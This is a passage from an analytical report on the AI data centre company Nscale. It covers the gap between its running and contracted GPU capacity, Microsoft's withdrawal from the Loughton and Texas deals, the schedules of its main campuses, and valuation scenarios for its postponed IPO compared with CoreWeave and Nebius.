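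Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* puts the build time for a fixed data centre at 24 to 36 months, while modular units, which arrive largely assembled, take only months. Nscale has saved time by renting space in other companies' buildings and taking over powered sites from bitcoin miners.

### Running, contracted and hoped-for capacity

Developers measure data centres in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. Nscale publishes several capacity figures, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

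| Type of capacity | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of August 2026, at five sites | 25,000 | 55 megawatts |
| Running in November 2026, at seven sites | 50,000 | Not disclosed |
| Active and contracted, November 2026 | 461,000 | 1.37 gigawatts |
| Potential power for future development | None assigned | 10 gigawatts |

The November figures come from ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), which relays Data Center Dynamics' account of the amended filing. If the new GPUs use as much power as the earlier ones, about 2.2 kilowatts each including cooling, Nscale now has about 110 megawatts running. That is 8% of the contracted total and about 1% of the 10 gigawatts.

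The 10 gigawatts covers agreements to buy power and sites that Nscale owns or controls for the long term, for example through a long lease, as in Texas. Nscale may have the right to develop a site that does not yet have a generator, a building or a customer. More than 8 of the 10 gigawatts appear to come from Monarch, the West Virginia campus, which has yet to open.

The number of GPUs Nscale still has to install has also grown, from about 264,000 in early August to 411,000. At that time it had about 25,000 running out of nearly 289,000 active or contracted, according to The Next Web. It has since doubled the number running but added 172,000 to the total, so the share running has risen only from 9% to 11%.

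### What happened at Loughton

In early 2025 Nscale chose Loughton, just outside London, for its first British data centre. According to Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion*, the original plan was for a 50-megawatt site with up to 45,000 GPUs, opening in the fourth quarter of 2026, with room to expand to 90 megawatts. Nscale also planned several modular data centres elsewhere in Britain for the second half of 2025. Its September 2026 filing listed five running sites, none of them in Britain, so it seems to have missed that target as well.

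The plan became much more prominent on 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, when Nscale (2025) announced that it would build the UK's largest AI supercomputer with Microsoft and set up Stargate UK with OpenAI and Nvidia. Its British projects would have up to 58,640 GPUs in total. Loughton would get 23,040 of these, about half the earlier maximum but of a newer type, and Nscale now expected to install them by the first quarter of 2027. Eastern Eye attributes the later date to the wait for Nvidia's latest processors. It also reports that the site was an old scaffolding warehouse and that the town council wanted proof that residents wouldn't pay for the project through their bills.

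Nscale had planning permission and an agreed 90-megawatt grid connection for its Essex data centre, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. In July 2026 it emerged that the connection would not be ready in time for the site to open in 2027. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported that Nscale was talking to the American company Bloom Energy about powering the site with solid oxide fuel cells until the connection was ready. These cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

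By October the expected delay had grown from months to years. Grid officials told Nscale the site would not have adequate power until the 2030s. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026), quoting The Register, put the date in the early to mid-2030s. On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had dropped the site. Microsoft confirmed this the next day but said the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

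Microsoft gives no reason in that statement, and Reuters had not identified one the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). The power delay is still the obvious explanation, because a customer that ordered computing for 2027 has little use for it in 2033, when the chips in the order will be several generations old.

Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue". It said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources there and at other British sites. Its explanation is partly fair, because Nscale did have an agreed connection and *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) describes grid capacity as a major bottleneck for data centres across the country.

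But the grid may not have been the only part of the project behind schedule. In March 2026, before the grid delay was public, the Guardian found that construction had not started. Nscale then had about a year left to finish installing the GPUs. Converting a warehouse is quicker than building from scratch, but a year would still have been very tight to do the building work and install the cooling and 23,040 GPUs.

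Losing Loughton does little direct damage to Nscale's plans. The site's 23,040 GPUs equal only 5% of the company's current total, and a person familiar with the matter told AFP that the site was a small part of Microsoft's agreements. Nscale's active and contracted capacity was 1.37 gigawatts both before and after the withdrawal, so Nscale either had not counted the site or has replaced it. Reviving Loughton will be harder, because fuel cells would need a large gas supply and would probably produce more expensive electricity than the grid, and Nscale has no announced customer there to pay for it.

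### Microsoft's unused option in Texas

News broke on 5 November that Microsoft had pulled back a second time, by turning down its option on another 700 megawatts at Nscale's Texas campus. Nscale had scheduled that capacity for late 2027. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a source's claim that Microsoft made the decision months before Nscale's September filing. The Financial Times, which broke the story, estimated that the option could have been worth tens of billions of dollars.

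Microsoft left the Loughton project, which Nscale could no longer deliver on time. In Texas, it kept its existing agreement and chose not to order more, so that decision isn't evidence of a construction problem. It also doesn't change Nscale's contract total, which excluded optional extensions. But Microsoft has now turned down about 2 gigawatts of possible expansion in 2026, including the 1.35 gigawatts it gave up in West Virginia over the summer. Those 2 gigawatts exceed all the capacity Nscale has under contract.

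Nscale is offering the unused Texas capacity to several other large customers, the same source said. EconoTimes reported that Texas's governor-elect had pledged to halt data centre approvals until a legislative session had considered residents' interests. A halt would be more likely to affect a future 700-megawatt expansion than a campus where Nscale already has a lease, a customer and a loan.

### The four largest projects

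Nscale's remaining commitments are mostly at four sites:

| Site | Power source | Customer | Planned size | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Grid, mainly hydropower | Microsoft | 230 megawatts | 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, under the original plan | Under construction |
| Sines, Portugal | Grid | Microsoft | 12,600 GPUs, then more than 66,000 | Larger order from late 2027 | First GPUs running |
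| Ward County, Texas | Grid, at a bitcoin miner's site | Microsoft | 240 megawatts, about 104,000 GPUs | In phases from the third quarter of 2026 | At most about a quarter running |
| Mason County, West Virginia | Gas generators on site | Anthropic | About 460 megawatts contracted | From late 2027 | Main financing still to come |

**Narvik** has northern Norway's plentiful hydropower, but Nscale will almost certainly miss its target there. When OpenAI was still the intended customer, Nscale promised 100,000 GPUs at the site by the end of 2026, but in November it had only half that number across all its sites. At about 2.2 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs would need 220 megawatts, nearly the campus's full capacity, and lenders have yet to agree to fund the expansion that makes up half the campus. Nscale may have agreed a later schedule with Microsoft when Microsoft replaced OpenAI.

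Construction has also had problems. Wheatley reported cooling leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire at an unnamed Norwegian site. Narvik is the most likely candidate because it is Nscale's main building project in the country. Leaks are a familiar problem in liquid-cooled data centres and can usually be fixed, but engineers have to find and repair them before they can safely run expensive chips nearby.

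**Sines** looks the safest of the four. Nscale already has GPUs running there, and the campus has permission for 1.2 gigawatts, far more than Nscale needs for its present orders. Data Centre Review reported that the larger Microsoft order, for more than 66,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, comes with a second building of 200 megawatts. The Energy Mag gives late 2027 as the start of that deployment. The building still has to be finished and the chips installed, but neither depends on a distant grid upgrade.

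Ward County is the best near-term test of whether Nscale can handle a large installation. When Nscale announced the campus in October 2025, it expected the site to open in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). Nscale had no American site running at the end of August. Even if every GPU it has started since then were in Texas, the campus would have only 25,000 of its planned 104,000. Most of the work was still ahead in November, though this doesn't prove that Nscale is late, because it had promised delivery in phases.

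Nscale is also fitting out smaller sites with partners. It expected 40 megawatts at Madison, North Carolina, to come online by 2026, with 99 megawatts of power secured from the utility Duke Energy. It also planned more than 4,600 GPUs for 2026 at a campus in Keflavik, Iceland, owned by the data centre company Verne. These projects could quickly raise the number of running GPUs, but investors can learn little from them about whether Nscale can build a campus from scratch.

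### West Virginia's private power station

**Monarch**, the campus in Mason County, is the most ambitious project. Nscale bought its developer in March 2026, acquiring a site of up to 2,250 acres and a state-certified microgrid, a local power network that can run separately from the main grid. *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026) reported that Nscale planned to have the data centre operating from late 2027 and had promised not to use drinking water for cooling. According to The Information, the company aims for the first 2 gigawatts in 2028 and about 8 gigawatts by 2031.

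The small generators spare Nscale a wait for the grid and let it add power in steps. If the planned 1,000 or so generators supply the first 2 gigawatts, each produces about 2 megawatts. Anthropic's 460 megawatts would then require about 230 generators, plus spares. Nscale could start serving Anthropic while still installing the rest, and one broken generator would remove only a tiny part of the supply.

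In return, Nscale takes on work that a utility would normally do. It has to connect the gas, install and maintain hundreds of engines, and keep the voltage steady while thousands of GPUs start and stop work at the same time. If the microgrid failed, the campus would have no main grid to fall back on. A fuel shortage or a fault in the controls could stop many generators at once, even if the site had plenty of spares.

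The schedule leaves little room for delays. The late 2027 date is about 20 months after Nscale bought the developer and 16 months after it signed up Anthropic, while a fixed site usually takes 24 to 36 months. The previous owner had done some of the preparation, which should save time, but in November Nscale still lacked the financing to order all the equipment.

Anthropic appears to want more capacity at Monarch. On 29 September it exercised a right to negotiate for a second building there, which gave the two companies 60 days to reach an agreement, ServerNews reported. Counted from that date, the period ended on 28 November. Once they sign, Anthropic has 15 working days to seek a third building. A signed deal would be further evidence of demand, but Nscale would also have to finance and finish a second building when it had not yet opened the first.

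### How much the recent progress proves

The best evidence that Nscale can deliver on time is that it started 25,000 GPUs at powered sites in about two and a half months, as many as in the previous two years. In November it switched on its first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, the type it plans to use in Portugal and West Virginia, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Nscale didn't name the site, and a first installation can be small, but the company now has some experience with the hardware it needs most.

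Even at the autumn's pace of about 10,000 GPUs a month, Nscale would need another 41 months to install the remaining 411,000, finishing in spring 2030. To finish by the end of 2028, it would have to average about 16,000 a month. That increase is demanding but possible, since a large campus can take tens of thousands of chips quickly once the power and cooling work.

Nscale has done better where someone else had already provided the building or the power, such as at its colocation sites, than where it had to wait for a new connection or build more of the site itself, as at Loughton and probably Narvik. The recent doubling is therefore good evidence that Nscale can fill Sines and Ward County, but much weaker evidence that it can build Monarch on time.

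### Deliveries that would settle the question

The number of running GPUs will be the easiest figure to check in the next filing. If Nscale keeps adding them at the autumn's pace, it should have about 90,000 by mid-March 2027, when it hopes to list. A much lower number would mean deliveries had slowed just when the Texas campus should be speeding them up. Once that campus is full, the total should be at least 129,000, even if all the GPUs added this autumn went there. Microsoft's acceptance of the Texas capacity would be stronger evidence than an announcement that the machines were on.

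Investors need to know how many megawatts are in service at Narvik and whether Microsoft has accepted a new completion date. A serious revival of Loughton would require a signed power supply contract and a customer. Without them, investors should give the site no value, however committed Nscale remains to it.

The decisive test is whether Anthropic accepts its first capacity at Monarch around the end of 2027. That will come at least eight months after a March listing, so the first public shareholders would have to judge the project on earlier signs. The most useful signs would be firm delivery dates for the generators, a working gas connection and a building ready for cooling equipment by about the middle of 2027. Satellite photographs could confirm some of the building work without Nscale's help.

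## What public investors would pay for Nscale

The only valuation Nscale has published is $14.6 billion, in a March 2026 announcement. All later figures come from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. The reported target was up to $25 billion in August. By September, some reports put it at about $30 billion, and the Financial Times put it at up to $35 billion. None of these figures can be confirmed from the prospectus, because its price range is still blank. Unnamed sources also told Bloomberg that Nscale planned to raise about $3 billion but that the details could change, according to PYMNTS.

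In mid-October, a group of prospective investors said that a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion was more likely to find buyers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 张 in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*. Reported valuations had ranged from $16 billion to $35 billion in about a month, though Nscale's contracts had hardly changed. The range could be that wide because most of the company's value depends on what happens after 2027.

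### Three ways to price a company that has barely started

Investors usually value a profitable company as a multiple of its profit. Nscale has no profit, so they have to use its revenue, its expected revenue or its capacity.

**Current revenue** is the simplest basis for a valuation. Nscale's third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $668 million, so a $35 billion valuation is 52 times revenue. 张 gives a multiple of 107 at $30 billion because that calculation uses revenue from the first half of the year, which was much lower. On third-quarter revenue, $30 billion is 45 times revenue, and the investors' range is 24 to 28 times.

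Valuing Nscale at a multiple of its revenue also means assuming that the revenue will last. 张 cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025. 金融界 attributed about the same share to Microsoft. The two accounts can't both be right, so the source of most of that revenue is uncertain.

The value of the shares understates what investors are paying for the business, because lenders have a claim on it too. Someone who pays $100,000 for a flat and takes over a $300,000 mortgage has bought a $400,000 flat. Similarly, investors value a business by adding the company's debt to the value of its shares and subtracting its cash. Nscale had $5.52 billion of debt and $3.58 billion of cash at the end of September, so this adjustment raises the multiple only from 52 to 55.

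Debt matters far more when the valuation is compared with forecast revenue. If all Nscale's contracts ran at once, they would bring in about $18 billion a year, and a $35 billion valuation would be less than twice that. But comparing future revenue with today's debt makes almost any half-built data centre company look cheap, because it leaves out the cost of finishing construction. To earn the $18 billion, Nscale would have to build about another 1.26 gigawatts, which would cost about $50 billion at $40 billion a gigawatt. Adding this to the share value and existing net debt gives $87 billion, or 4.9 times the forecast revenue.

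The third measure is **capacity**. At a valuation of $35 billion, investors would pay about $26 million for each megawatt under contract, or roughly $320 million for each megawatt running in November. Of the 55 megawatts running in August, 48 were in rented space, so the price wouldn't always include a building.

### Which assumption matters most

A rough model can combine these measures by assuming that 80% of the contracted capacity is running in early 2029 and brings in $14.4 billion a year, and that investors then value the whole business at five times revenue. The model subtracts existing net debt and the cost of building the capacity. It uses a building cost of $40 billion a gigawatt, below The Information's estimate of more than $50 billion, because some of the sites use earlier chips or rented buildings. It then discounts the result by 15% a year for two years, the return that shareholders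 might want for the risk.

These are illustrative assumptions, and the table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Value of the shares in early 2027 |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $23 billion |
| All contracted capacity running | $28 billion |
| 60% running, and the rest never built | $18 billion |
| Everything a year late | $20 billion |
| Building cost of $50 billion a gigawatt | $16 billion |
| Building cost of $30 billion a gigawatt | $31 billion |
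| Business worth four times revenue | $12 billion |
| Business worth six times revenue | $34 billion |
| Anthropic leaves after the site is built, with no replacement | Nothing |

Shareholders lose the most if Nscale loses Anthropic after spending the money. The remaining business would be worth about $35 billion, less than the $41 billion owed to the people who financed it. A site that Nscale never builds costs shareholders much less, because Nscale doesn't have to pay for it.

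Among the less extreme cases, the revenue multiple matters most. Lenders are owed the same amount when the value of the business changes, so shareholders take the whole gain or loss. Raising the multiple from five to six makes the business 20% more valuable and the shares almost 50% more valuable.

A buyer who pays six times annual revenue pays more than Nscale's contracts will bring in over their average 5.7 years, even before running costs are deducted. The extra value has to come from renewals, new tenants or spare land and power. In this model, a valuation near $35 billion is possible only if investors believe Nscale's sites will still be in demand in the mid-2030s.

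### How CoreWeave and Nebius compare

CoreWeave's IPO is the closest precedent. The company sold 37.5 million shares instead of the planned 49 million and cut the price to $40 a share, well below the planned range. Nvidia ordered about $250 million worth. The shares opened at $39 and closed at $40.

At its IPO, CoreWeave had about 1.3 gigawatts of contracted power, close to Nscale's 1.37 gigawatts today. But it already had around 360 megawatts running, more than three times Nscale's likely figure. CoreWeave's $23 billion valuation worked out to roughly $18 million per contracted megawatt. The middle of the investors' range for Nscale, $17.5 billion, works out to about $13 million per megawatt, a discount to CoreWeave's IPO. Nscale's highest reported target, $35 billion, works out to about $26 million, a large premium.

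The next table adds the two companies' positions in early 2026, using their own results for the last quarter of 2025:

| Company | Share value | Annualised quarterly revenue | Multiple of revenue | Signed contracts | Share value per dollar of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave at its IPO | $23 billion | $3.0 billion | 8 | $27 billion | $0.85 |
| CoreWeave, early 2026 | About $46 billion | $6.3 billion | 7 | $67 billion | $0.69 |
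| Nebius, early 2026 | About $21 billion | $0.9 billion | 23 | About $20 billion | About $1 |
| Nscale at $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 26 | $106 billion | $0.17 |
| Nscale at $35 billion | $35 billion | $0.7 billion | 52 | $106 billion | $0.33 |

Nscale looks expensive relative to its revenue but cheap relative to its contracts. The low figure in the last column mostly reflects how much of the contracted work is still to be done, though Nscale's backers can use it to argue that the company is undervalued. When CoreWeave listed, customers were paying it $3 billion a year, so investors had some evidence that it could turn contracts into revenue. 张 also reports that Anthropic can leave its contract without further obligation, presumably if Nscale misses its targets.

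Nebius is closer to Nscale in size. At $17.5 billion, Nscale would sell for a similar multiple of revenue, so the investors' range wasn't unusually low. Nebius also had less need of outside money at the time, with about $4 billion of debt and a similar amount of cash. CoreWeave owed around $20 billion, and counting that debt raises its multiple from 7 to about 10. CoreWeave planned to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, and Nebius $16 billion to $20 billion. Nscale's $30 billion campus would cost about as much as CoreWeave, with nine times Nscale's revenue, planned to spend that year.

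These share prices predate the swings of autumn 2026, so they are more useful for ranking the companies than for setting a price in March.

CoreWeave's shares have been too volatile for its IPO price to be much of a guide to later prices. They fell below $40 in April 2025, reached about $187 that June and ended the year a little above $70. People who bought at the IPO did well, but those who bought at the peak had lost more than 60% by December. CoreWeave lost about a quarter of its market value in the second week of October 2026, 张 reported, and its shares fell sharply again in November.

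CoreWeave's lenders were worried too. By mid-October, the price of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, and the yield on its unsecured bonds due in 2032 had reached 15%. The implied chance of default is probably too high, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk. But the bond yield is a real borrowing cost. If Nscale borrowed $30 billion at 15% and repaid it over six years, it would pay about $7.9 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire rent. A loan secured on the campus should be cheaper, especially with a guarantee from Nvidia.

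### A weak market or a weak company

If the market caused the postponement, similar companies should have run into trouble at about the same time. Four did in less than a month, by 张's count:

- SB Energy, a SoftBank company, postponed its IPO after investors balked at a valuation above $50 billion.
- Firmus, an Australian AI data centre company, cut its IPO price by 25% and then withdrew.
- Vitro, owned by the Philippine telecoms group PLDT, put off listing its data centre property trust until 2027.
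- AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, did the same with a $1.5 billion trust in Singapore, even after raising the promised yield to about 6%.

Share prices fell as well. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, lost about 5.5% in its worst week since April 2025, and chip stocks lost about 11.5%. Nebius fell 32% in two weeks. Bonds that finance risky data centre projects had dropped from an average price of 101.5 in June to 94.7 in October.

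The fall in neocloud shares was large enough to explain most of the cut in Nscale's valuation. If $30 billion had been a fair price before the sell-off, a fall like CoreWeave's would have reduced it to $22.5 billion, and one like Nebius's to about $20.4 billion. Those falls would account for 60% to 77% of the drop to $17.5 billion. Some of the remaining gap may be because the $30 billion, which was only a target, was too high from the start.

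The timing also suggests that investors were reacting to the market. 李 reported that they cited the failure of Firmus's IPO when they suggested the lower range. The report appeared on the same weekend as the news that Microsoft had left Loughton, so investors had probably formed their view before they knew about Microsoft's departure. Nscale was also still answering the SEC's comments and had not begun formal marketing, so it might not have listed in October even in a good market.

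But investors were still buying AI shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November, the day major US indexes hit seven-month lows over worries about AI. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed 17% above the IPO price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The shares rose even though Anthropic had lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it from a one-off charge.

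Anthropic, which had $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, is too large and famous to be a good comparison for Nscale. But its success shows that an AI company could still sell shares in November. Goldman Sachs's credit analysts had offered a better explanation than a general lack of demand in October: investors were separating companies that could pay for their own growth from those that continually needed outside money. Nscale is clearly in the second group, as are CoreWeave and Firmus.

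Nscale's own problems made it harder to persuade investors. Besides Loughton, Lee (2026), in *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*, pointed to Microsoft's decision not to expand in Texas. 张 places the Norwegian leaks and fire at Glomfjord, Nscale's original site, rather than at Narvik, which makes Narvik look somewhat safer than before. Glomfjord is six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. Although the site is small, finishing it on time would have given investors some evidence that Nscale could build the campus for which it was seeking $30 billion.

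The market therefore better explains why Nscale couldn't list at $30 billion in the autumn. The company's own problems help explain why it couldn't persuade investors to make an exception, and those problems may matter more in March if the market has recovered.

### What existing shareholders lose and gain by waiting

Investors who valued Nscale at $14.6 billion in March could lose money even if it listed at $17.5 billion. At a 15% discount, the convertible notes would become about $3.95 billion of shares, and new investors would own another $3 billion. If the $17.5 billion includes all of those shares, existing shareholders would be left with about $10.6 billion, 28% less than in March. They would need a valuation of about $21.6 billion to break even, and more if Nscale has issued other shares since then. At $30 billion, their stake would be worth about $23 billion.

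The whole range that investors suggested is below that break-even point, so the March investors have a strong reason to prefer a delay, whatever they think of the company's prospects.

The figures could also improve in a few months. If revenue grew by 61% again in the fourth quarter, it would reach an annual rate of about $1.07 billion. At the multiple implied by the investors' range, Nscale would then be worth about $28 billion. That is optimistic, because investors usually pay a lower multiple as revenue catches up with the contracts they have already counted. But even half of that increase would take Nscale past the break-even point.

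In the rough model above, opening every site three months late would reduce the value of the shares by only about $0.8 billion. The greater danger is that Nscale can't raise the money in time and loses the Anthropic contract. Anthropic's own IPO has made the company a safer tenant for Nscale's lenders, but has also given it more money to spend on computing elsewhere.

Nscale may also face more competition for investors' money in 2027. OpenAI, Vitro and AirTrunk plan to list that year, and SB Energy could return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If he is right, the market should have room for a $3 billion sale, but fund managers who can buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic directly will have less reason to take the risk of owning a company that rents data centre capacity to them.
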